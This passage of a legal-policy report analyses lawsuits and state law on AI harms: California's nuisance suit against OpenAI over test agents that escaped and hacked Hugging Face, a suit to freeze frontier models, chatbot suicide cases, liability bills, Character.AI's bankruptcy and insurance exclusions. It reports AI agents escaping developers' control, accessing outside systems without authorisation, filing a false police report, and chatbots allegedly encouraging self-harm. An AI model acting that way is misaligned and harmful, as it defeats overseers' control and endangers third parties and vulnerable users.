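The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to Mills. The complaint names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both, the total would be $400,000. The total could be much larger if the state counted misleading statements instead. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California courts counted about 240,000 deceptive marketing communications by Johnson & Johnson and imposed a penalty of about $302 million. Counting the people who relied on a blog post about sandbox security would be much harder. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*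 (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking damages, but the complaint's title lists penalties and court orders, neither of which would compensate Hugging Face.

The complaint's title does not cite SB 53, and press accounts describe only nuisance and unfair-competition claims. The state had already concluded that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. A suit under that law would have brought fines of at most $1 million per violation, with no express power to change how OpenAI works. SB 53 could still enter the case through the unfair-competition law's ban on "unlawful" business practices, if the evidence shows that OpenAI failed to follow its published safety framework.

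Like charity law, these older laws would probably survive a federal statute aimed at state AI rules, although Congress could word such a statute broadly enough to block a court order about model development.

### Public nuisance in tobacco, lead-paint and opioid cases

California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as something that harms health or obstructs the free use of property, among other things. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a "considerable number of persons". The classic examples are a blocked road and a polluted river. Since the 1990s, states and cities have also used public nuisance law to sue industries that sell harmful products, with very mixed results.

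Mississippi sued the cigarette makers in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating smokers, and its suit included a nuisance claim. Other states followed with suits under various legal theories. In 1998 the companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to accept limits on their advertising. No jury had ruled on the nuisance claims, so the settlement did little to establish that the doctrine applied.

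Courts in Rhode Island and California disagreed about whether paint makers were liable for the harm from lead paint. Rhode Island won a jury verdict against paint makers in 2006, but the state's supreme court threw it out in 2008. The court reasoned that the companies no longer controlled the paint when it poisoned children, and that the harm took place in private homes and so did not interfere with a right held in common by the public. In California, ten cities and counties persuaded a judge to order three companies to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe. An appeals court upheld the companies' liability in 2017 because they had promoted lead paint for indoor use while knowing the danger, but it limited the order to homes built before 1951. The companies settled for $305 million in 2019, 19 years after the case began.

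Courts split again over opioids. An Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million in 2019, but the state's supreme court reversed him in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. That same month, a California judge rejected similar claims by local governments after a trial. In 2022, a federal judge in San Francisco found that the pharmacy chain Walgreens had helped create a nuisance by filling suspicious prescriptions, and Walgreens later paid the city $230 million. Opioid companies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion nationwide, mostly to avoid further trials.

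### Do escaped agents fit the doctrine?

The objections that defeated Rhode Island and Oklahoma are weaker against OpenAI. The harm came from its own agents, which attacked a stranger from its own systems during a test it had designed, rather than from other people misusing a lawful product it had sold. That is closer to a factory whose chemicals leak into a river than to a paint maker whose product sits on a wall for 50 years. OpenAI might argue that it did not control the agents either, since they acted on their own, but a factory owner who has lost control of a leak is still responsible for it. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) reports that Bonta anticipated this argument at his press conference, where he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

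Bonta will find it harder to show that the attack interfered with a public right. Hugging Face is one company, and it can bring its own lawsuit over a break-in. Bonta argues that everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet has to bear the cost of guarding against OpenAI's experiments. He warns that escaped agents could disrupt power grids, hospitals, emergency systems and banks. This part of the case concerns future harm. Judges can stop a threatened nuisance before anyone gets hurt, but they generally want evidence that the danger is real and close. The 80 incidents help the state because they suggest that agents keep escaping, but they do not show that any agent came near a hospital's systems.

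Timing could also be a problem, because abatement means ending a nuisance that still exists. OpenAI says it has improved its safety since the summer, according to Wells, so Bonta has to show that the danger continues. OpenAI's caution may help him, because the company will struggle to convince a judge that it has fixed the problem while withholding the details of what went wrong.

### What an abatement order could require

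A judge who found a nuisance would order OpenAI to remove the hazard. In the lead-paint case, that meant paying for the inspection and repair of homes. A laboratory's hazard is the next escape, so an order would have to deal with how it runs its tests. The complaint asks for changes to OpenAI's practices, and a judge could plausibly require some of these:

- a test environment with no physical connection to the internet for models that can hack
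- staff who watch the tests as they happen and have authority to stop them
- notice to the attorney general, and to the owners of any system that an agent enters, within a fixed number of days
- an outside auditor with access to the test logs, at OpenAI's expense

None of these measures would stop OpenAI from training a more capable model. Courts can shut down an operation that its owner cannot run safely, so a judge could go further and suspend a category of testing until OpenAI proves that it can contain the agents. A judge would probably try the narrower measures first.

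Such an order would set a minimum standard, which SB 53 does not, but it would bind only OpenAI. Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would not have to follow its terms, though their lawyers would probably read them closely. A later judge might treat the terms as evidence of what a careful developer does.

### Four nonprofits ask a court to stop development

Four days before California sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups filed a more ambitious case in the same San Francisco court. Their lead lawyer is Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business as defendants. The groups want a judge to stop all five from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated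 Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

The complaint uses incidents at several companies to argue that the problem extends beyond OpenAI. Its examples include unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes executives, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

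Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the groups call unlawful:

1. recursive self-improvement of AI systems
2. developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
3. deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
4. deploying systems that hack other people's computers
5. deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

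Hacking other people's computers is a crime, so the fourth practice fits the word "unlawful" fairly well. No California statute forbids building general intelligence, so to challenge that work the groups have to persuade a judge that it is itself a public nuisance or that it is "unfair".

Unlike the attorney general, the nonprofits must also show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. Voters imposed this requirement on private plaintiffs in 2004 through Proposition 64. Before then, anyone could sue under the Unfair Competition Law on behalf of the public. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threats that the companies' models pose. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023, when it let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna over a policy that the association's staff had spent more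 than 200 hours responding to. Money spent on preparing the lawsuit itself does not count.

| | Attorney general | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|
| Right to sue under the Unfair Competition Law | Automatic | Must have lost money or property because of the practice |
| Right to sue directly over a public nuisance | Yes | Only with a special injury of their own |
| Evidence before suing | Subpoenas | Public sources |
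| Civil penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation | None |
| Injunction | Yes | Yes |
| Companies sued here | One | Five |

The nonprofits would have to trace their spending to each of the five companies. After the Hugging Face attack, that looks easier to do with OpenAI than with Meta. One advantage of their suit over the state's is that a settlement between Bonta and OpenAI would not automatically end it.

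The breadth of their request seriously weakens it, because a judge would have to find the whole industry's main activity unlawful on evidence that varies from company to company. But the request does address a real difficulty. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, and developers that agree to stop together risk an antitrust suit. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report of a separate case that accuses four of the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. A court order against all the companies would involve no such agreement.

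### OpenAI's reply and the limits of judges

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that Bonta's suit seemed to "single out OpenAI" over a problem that all the big laboratories have found, Barmann reported. Pusateri added that the company took misalignment (AI behaviour that its developers did not intend) seriously and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. His complaint about consistency is fair, since models at Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to outside systems, but it is a weak legal defence. A polluter does not escape liability because its neighbours also pollute, and other laboratories' knowledge of the problem supports Bonta's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen it.

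On the day of the suit, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing, according to Mills. The timing suggests that the investigation had some influence, although OpenAI was also facing the Florida and Texas requests for outside review. OpenAI can end this voluntary programme whenever it likes, unless an injunction requires it to continue.

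The most general objection to both suits is that judges are the wrong people to supervise model training. They have no technical staff, they hear only the evidence the parties bring, and their orders can stay in force long after the technology has changed. The U.S. Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 2011, when it stopped several states from using federal nuisance law to limit power plants' carbon emissions. Justice Ginsburg wrote that judges lack the scientific, economic and technological resources of an agency. But in that case Congress had already authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate those emissions, and the court left open whether states could sue under their own nuisance laws.

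Courts sometimes manage complicated institutions. In 2006, a federal judge put health care in California's prisons under an outside receiver after the state had failed for years to fix it. Judges can appoint experts and ask both sides to propose terms. Keeping test agents off the internet is a narrower task than directing AI research, and OpenAI's own policies could supply much of the standard. The objection carries more weight against the nonprofits, because a judge who froze development would have to decide when it could safely resume, and there is no accepted test for that.

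California law allows a similar objection. Courts can decline to issue an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law if it would make them do a regulator's work, as they have done in disputes over health-care finance and nursing-home staffing. For now OpenAI would have trouble using this argument, because no California agency oversees how companies test AI models. But two days after Bonta sued, Governor Newsom proposed mandatory outside oversight of AI developers. If the legislature creates a body to provide it, OpenAI could ask the judge to leave the technical terms to that body.

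## Injury suits and state liability law

Anyone who wants compensation for an injury, as Hugging Face might after the July attack, has to sue under tort law, which determines when one party must pay for harming another outside a contract. In the United States, most of these rules come from the states, whose judges developed them case by case and whose legislatures change them by statute. Federal judges also apply state tort law when an injured person in one state sues a company from another.

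Congress can override state liability law. In 1986 it moved most claims over vaccine side effects into a federal compensation programme, and in 2005 it protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their guns. It has passed no similar law for AI developers.

A company cannot escape these suits just by being based elsewhere. In 2021 the U.S. Supreme Court held that Ford had to face suits in Montana and Minnesota over crashes there because it did so much business in both states, even though it had first sold the cars in other states. An AI company that advertises and sells subscriptions in a state can probably be sued there over injuries in that state too.

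### What an injured person has to prove

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. The plaintiff, the person who sues, must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused real harm. Judge Learned Hand set out a well-known standard for reasonable care in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. Under that standard, a defendant is careless if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution could be expected to prevent. Suppose a $1 million safety test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident. The expected harm is $5 million, so skipping the test is careless. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but they make the same comparison more loosely.

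Under a doctrine called negligence per se, breaking a safety law can also count as proof of carelessness. Private plaintiffs might eventually be able to use SB 53 this way, since a developer that breaks its own published safety framework also breaks the statute. No court has tested this, and California applies the doctrine only to the kind of harm a law was meant to prevent, which for SB 53 means catastrophes.

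Under strict product liability, a company that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, even if the company was careful. The plaintiff still has to prove a defect, usually either a design whose risks outweigh its benefits or a missing warning. Courts have traditionally applied this rule to physical goods, not to ideas. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit rejected a claim by two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, because the book's contents were not a product. The court suggested that software that fails to do its job might be a product.

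To prove causation under either theory, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the two are linked closely enough to make it fair to hold the defendant responsible. Both are hard to show in suicide cases, because the person may have been ill for years and courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the chain of causation.

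### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October. According to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*, she alleged that a chatbot had drawn him into a dependent and at times sexualised relationship and did not respond adequately when he talked about self-harm. The defendants were the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, which had employed both men before they started the company and later rehired them.

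In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway mostly denied the defendants' request to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy.

The defendants' main argument was that a chatbot's words are speech, which the First Amendment protects. In earlier cases, families had sued over songs and role-playing games after teenagers' suicides, and the makers had won on free-speech grounds. Judge Conway agreed that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she found that the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model count as speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that they did. She left the question open for later in the case.

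The defendants also argued that product liability did not apply because the app was a service. Conway treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for her complaints about ideas expressed in the conversations. This fits the mushroom case, but the distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot. If a character turns a conversation with a child sexual, that could be an idea expressed in one chat or the predictable result of how the company trained and tuned its model.

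Conway also let claims against Google go ahead, on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. The ruling mattered because it allowed both the negligence and the product claims to continue, as Wondrasek notes in *Character.AI Lawsuits 2026*, and a trial would have put the companies before a jury.

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and other families. The companies disclosed no terms and admitted no liability in the filings, Fortune reported. The settlement avoided a trial and a precedent, so Conway's opinion remains one trial judge's view, which other judges may follow or ignore. The American Enterprise Institute expected long litigation over the questions the opinion left unresolved.

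Garcia's suit seems to have changed the app more than the law. In late 2025 Character Technologies barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. By then it also faced state investigations, some of them prompted by the suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

### Raine v. OpenAI

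Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim strict liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and a breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to MLex's *California litigation over chatbot safety*. They say ChatGPT discussed suicide with Adam over several months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later alleged that OpenAI had loosened its rules on conversations about suicide before he died, which would support a finding of deliberate misconduct and therefore a larger award.

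OpenAI denies that it caused Adam Raine's death. The company says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had thought about suicide long before he used ChatGPT, and that he broke the terms of use. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI announced parental controls.

The case is now one of 12 from across California that Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated in February 2026, when he granted a request to do so and paused the suits until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight cases that the request discussed. Five involve deaths, of people aged 16 to 48, and only two involve minors, so age checks and parental controls would not have helped in the other six. The plaintiffs claim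 that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

No trial in the group appears to have started by early December, and new plaintiffs keep suing. Private plaintiffs filed five more complaints in the week that eight states sued OpenAI, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Three came from the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026), including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

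Coordination slows each family's case but makes the result more important. One judge will decide for the whole group whether ChatGPT is a product and whether OpenAI has a free-speech defence. The losing side can appeal through California's courts, whose published appellate decisions bind the state's trial judges, unlike a Florida federal judge's opinion.

### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the federal law that comes closest to protecting AI companies from injury suits. It bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. If a Facebook user posts a dangerous dare, the parents of a child injured attempting it generally cannot sue Facebook for hosting it.

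A chatbot writes its own replies, so its maker has trouble arguing under Section 230 that someone else provided them. The company can say that a reply merely rearranges its training data or follows the user's prompt, but accepting that argument would stretch the law a long way. Justice Gorsuch remarked at a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that Section 230 would probably not protect AI-generated content. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss Garcia's suit, but OpenAI has raised it in *Raine*.

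Social media companies have a better claim to Section 230 than AI developers, because their users write the posts, but the law has not always protected them. Plaintiffs in California avoided it by suing over features the companies built, such as endless scrolling. In *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles County Superior Court let these negligence claims proceed. In November 2025 she rejected the Section 230 defence again and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

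However, in 2023 Kuhl also dismissed the product-liability claims because she did not think a social media platform was a product. Her reasoning conflicts with Conway's, and neither opinion binds the judge who will hear *Raine*. The Raines have also claimed negligence, which gives them a fallback if they lose the product claims. They would then have to show what a careful developer would have done, and they would need OpenAI's internal documents for that.

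The First Amendment is the more serious threat to these suits. If a court ruled that chatbot output was fully protected speech, a plaintiff would have to fit the case into a narrow exception such as incitement. Incitement requires intent to cause immediate lawless action, and it is unclear whose intent would count when a model wrote the words. Claims about age checks or missing warnings would probably survive such a ruling because they do not depend on what the chatbot said.

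### How legislatures widen liability

Legislators can change any of these rules without waiting for judges. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July attack, OpenAI could not avoid liability by arguing that its agents had chosen the target themselves.

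AB 316 changes less than it seems to, because the defense it bans, blaming the software itself, was never strong. Courts do not treat software as a person who can be at fault. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, could not have foreseen it, or share the fault with others. For example, a developer can say that nobody could have predicted what the model did, as long as it presents this as a point about foreseeability. The law helps plaintiffs mostly by keeping a distracting argument out of the trial.

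A 2025 Rhode Island bill, S 358, would have imposed strict liability on AI developers. If a model injured someone who was not using it, by doing something that would be a tort if a human had done it, the developer would have had to compensate that person, however carefully it had tested the model. The bill did not pass that year.

Supporters of strict liability argue that outsiders cannot tell whether a developer was careful, because nobody has settled what careful training looks like and the developer holds the evidence. Under negligence law, a victim who cannot identify the missing precaution loses. Opponents reply that a developer would pay for every accident but collect only a small part of its model's benefit to society, so it might hold back useful products. But this objection applies to most industries, and strict liability has not stopped companies from making cars.

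### How legislatures narrow it

A safe harbour works in the opposite direction, protecting a company that meets a set standard. Since 2018, Ohio has let businesses sued over a data breach defend themselves by showing that they followed a recognised cybersecurity framework. SB 813, a 2025 California bill by state senator Jerry McNerney, proposed something similar for AI. Private bodies approved by the state would have certified developers, and early versions gave certified developers a defence in injury suits. The bill did not pass that year.

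A safe harbour for audited companies could give developers a reason to accept outside audits, which SB 53 does not require. But auditors would compete for the developers' business, and a lenient one might attract more of it. Juries can already treat a good audit as evidence of care. A safe harbour would take some or all of the decision about whether the developer was careful away from them, so the victim bears the loss when the auditor was wrong.

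Illinois considered a much broader shield in 2026. SB 3444, sponsored by Democratic state senator Bill Cunningham, covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. A frontier developer that had published safety and transparency reports would not have been liable for such harms unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified for the bill and Anthropic lobbied against it. SB 3444 does not appear to have become law. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires outside evaluation.

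The bill would, oddly, have made it harder for victims to win a lawsuit when more people were hurt. If a careless developer's model injured 99 people, they could have sued for ordinary negligence, but 100 would have had to prove recklessness, meaning that the company knew of a serious risk and ignored it. The developer would have given up little in return, since large frontier developers already publish safety frameworks and reports under California law.

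A liability shield mainly protects careless developers, because a developer that took reasonable care is not liable for negligence anyway. This weakens the best argument for a shield, which is that one disaster could bankrupt a developer over a risk that nobody understood.

### When the harm passes through someone else

Suits over chatbots and suicide involve the company and the person who died. The harms that most worry safety researchers, such as an attack with an engineered virus, would usually also involve a criminal. Courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another's crime unless the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to prevent it.

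OpenAI is already using this defence. A woman has sued it over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. The company has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, the company has failed to end a suit over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself after ChatGPT allegedly confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. His mother's estate has a separate case among the coordinated ones.

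A company that has been warned is in a weaker position. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because her former boyfriend had allegedly used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. Her lawyer said OpenAI had refused for months to act, while OpenAI said it suspended the account as soon as it learned of the situation. Within one business day, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and to hand over the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. Plaintiffs in injury suits mostly seek money, but this order came before any harm and changed what the company did that week.

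In *Tarasoff* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens a particular person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. By analogy, a judge could extend this duty to a company whose staff or software had flagged a dangerous user, though that would be harder if the company had millions of flagged conversations and no named victim.

Causation would be harder to prove after a catastrophe. If someone used a frontier model to help make a weapon, the victims would have to show that he could not have made it without the model, although he might also have used textbooks or another company's model. He might be dead or unwilling to testify. The developer could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseeable, because SB 53 requires large developers to assess this risk and report on it publicly. Disclosure laws can therefore help victims prove foreseeability,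 but they do little to show that the attacker needed the model.

### The bankruptcy of Character Technologies

A plaintiff who wins can collect only what the defendant has. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that the company's chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds".

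The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. According to court papers obtained by the news site 404 Media and relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million, and by August 2026 it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The company's bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most private suits against it. Secured lenders, the lawyers running the bankruptcy and some other creditors get paid first, and people with injury claims usually share what is left with ordinary suppliers. The company is also selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so the buyer would take over the app without responsibility for the harm it had already done.

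State enforcement suits are exempt from the automatic pause, but a state cannot collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general notified the court of safety and privacy problems that any sale had to address. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) points out that this notice was a reservation of rights, not a formal objection.

On 23 November a bipartisan group of 42 filed a challenge to the sale. Their main concern was the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026), the buyer would not have had to follow the company's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. The leading bidder, Smirks and Pangs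 Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when the company chose it. The states asked the judge to exclude children's chats from the sale and set conditions to protect users.

State privacy and consumer law can limit the sale of personal information in federal bankruptcy court. A company that promised its customers not to transfer their personal information generally needs the judge's approval to break that promise, and the judge must consider whether the sale would violate other laws. Character.AI's policy told users that the company did not sell personal information for money.

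The states have won part of what they asked for. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as a lead bidder only on condition that it name its backer, Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. After the auction on 1 December, the startup announced that it would not transfer the accounts or data of under-18 users to the buyer. The timing suggests that pressure from the attorneys general mattered. But the exclusion will miss children who successfully claimed to be adults, and adults' chats will still transfer with the app. The startup says this lets existing users keep their accounts and denies that it is selling data to a data buyer.

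Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, and Disney will pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of the company's technology, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The judge has yet to approve either deal, and the hearing is set for 7 and 8 December. *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) reported that only $24.7 million of the winning bid is cash. The two deals would therefore bring in about $44.7 million in cash, which is less than the company's debts even before any new award to an injured user.

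When an AI developer goes bankrupt, plaintiffs can also sue richer defendants. A family's suit filed in August 2026 names Google and both founders alongside Character Technologies, according to the law firm Gibbs Mura. Bankruptcy's automatic pause on lawsuits normally protects only the bankrupt company, so the claims against Google and the founders can probably continue. This makes Judge Conway's decision to keep Google in the Garcia case more useful to later plaintiffs than it seemed at the time.

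### Why a firm worth less than the harm takes too little care

The possibility of bankruptcy also makes liability a weaker deterrent, because a company has no financial reason to prevent losses that it will never pay. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

If a developer's model has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion of harm, a $20 million precaution that cuts the chance to 0.5 percent would prevent 0.5 percent of $10 billion, or $50 million, of expected harm. Under Judge Hand's test, leaving out the precaution is negligent because it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent.

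Now suppose the developer is strictly liable but worth only $500 million. After an accident it would lose everything it had, which is $500 million and not $10 billion. The precaution saves it 0.5 percent of $500 million, or $2.5 million. A company that cared only about money would not spend $20 million to save $2.5 million. The result depends on the company's size:

| What the developer is worth | What the precaution saves it | Does the $20 million pay off? |
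|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $2.5 million | No |
| $4 billion | $20 million | Breaks even |
| $10 billion or more | $50 million | Yes |

Negligence law gives developers a slightly stronger incentive here. A developer that takes the precaution owes nothing even if the accident happens, so it saves the whole expected payment of $5 million (1 percent of $500 million). That is still too little to justify the precaution, but the break-even point falls from $4 billion to $2 billion.

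Google could pay for a $10 billion accident, but a smaller laboratory might be unable to, and no company could pay for a pandemic. The table also overstates what developers could pay if most of their worth is in their shares, because a disaster would destroy much of that value just as the claims arrived. Investors valued Character Technologies at $1 billion in 2023, and three years later an auction of its assets raised less than 5 percent of that in cash.

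A state can make parent companies and suppliers share liability for damages a developer cannot pay, or require developers to carry insurance before they release a model. Raising damages does not help against a developer that already cannot pay.

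## State insurance regulators and cover for AI harm

A state that wants AI developers to be able to pay for the harm they cause could require them to carry insurance. Congress has largely left insurance regulation to the states, and every state has its own regulator, usually called a commissioner. Commissioners have no direct authority over AI developers, but they decide what insurers may sell. In 2026 they let many insurers stop covering harm from generative AI.

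### Why insurance belongs to the states

From 1869 the U.S. Supreme Court held that insurance was not interstate commerce, which left it to the states. The court reversed this position in 1944, in a price-fixing case against fire insurers. States feared that federal law would now override their rules and taxes on insurers, so Congress passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945. Under the act, a federal statute generally does not override a state law regulating "the business of insurance" unless the federal statute specifically relates to insurance.

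If Congress barred states from regulating AI models without mentioning insurance, a state's frontier AI law would be preempted, but its rules on what an insurance policy must cover would probably survive. The McCarran-Ferguson Act also removes the dormant Commerce Clause as an obstacle by permitting states to regulate and tax insurance. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a South Carolina tax that only out-of-state insurers had to pay.

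### What a commissioner does

A state's insurance commissioner licenses insurers and checks that they hold enough money to pay claims. Insurers must file their policy wording, and often their prices, with the commissioner, who can reject them. In some states the wording needs approval before an insurer uses it, and in others it takes effect unless the commissioner objects. Most states appoint their commissioners, but California and about ten others elect theirs.

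No insurance commissioner can order OpenAI to test a model, but an insurer can make testing a condition of a policy. The commissioner can influence such terms through the policy wording and discounts the office accepts. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) suggests that California's commissioner could use existing powers to encourage insurers to charge less for AI systems that an outside body has certified. New York is unusually well placed because the department that regulates its insurers will also run the RAISE Act.

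Most of what insurance regulators have written about AI concerns how insurers use it to set prices and decide claims, rather than cover for the harm it causes. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' coordinating body, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. Twelve states then tested a tool for examining insurers' AI systems between March and September 2026, according to *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* (Lawson, Goodwin and colleagues). None of this binds AI developers, but those that sell models to insurers might have to register under a proposal to list such vendors (Alston & Bird, *Insurance Insights*, 2026).

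### The exclusions for generative AI

Most American businesses buy commercial general liability insurance, which pays when the business injures someone, damages property or commits certain other wrongs, such as defamation. Policies written before chatbots became common do not mention AI, and brokers generally expect them to cover harm it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover, because they never decided to offer it or set a price for it.

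The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many insurers use. It filed new exclusions for generative AI in many states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026 (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). Insurers can choose whether to add them to a policy. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. A narrower form, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big "I", reports that both forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including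 text, images and code.

If a furniture maker's chatbot gives a customer the wrong assembly instructions and the bed collapses, an insurer using the broad exclusion would probably refuse to pay for the customer's injury. It would also refuse to pay the furniture maker's legal fees, which may matter more to a small firm than the damages. Under the narrow exclusion, the insurer would still cover the injury.

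Some insurers asked for broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could then lose its cover over an unfounded accusation, which is a good reason for a commissioner to reject the wording. AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI claims were likely to increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. AIG has also said it has no current plans to use the exclusion it filed.

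More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions, CSIS reports. Commissioners approved over 80 percent of the requests, with Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approving the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites a count by the news site The Information. The commissioners had a sound reason to agree, since an insurer forced to cover a risk it cannot price might run out of money, which would also hurt its other customers. In states where policy wording takes effect unless the commissioner objects, an approval may also mean little more than that the commissioner did not object.

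CSIS calls insurance the most important de facto regulator of AI deployment in the country and warns that firms may treat an uninsurable activity as a forbidden one. There is still little evidence that insurers are broadly retreating from AI cover. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reported 2,369 exclusion records in force in August, which is few for a country with about six million employers. By September, Rosanes was reporting the exclusion on thousands of general liability policies. Many businesses won't learn whether they have it until they renew or make a claim. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

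A business that loses its insurance cover for AI harm can seldom pass the cost of that harm on to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a customer that pays $200 a month can recover at most $2,400. Large developers promise to cover customers against some copyright claims, but not against injury or discrimination claims. According to CSIS, even large companies accept such terms because they have only a few developers to buy from.

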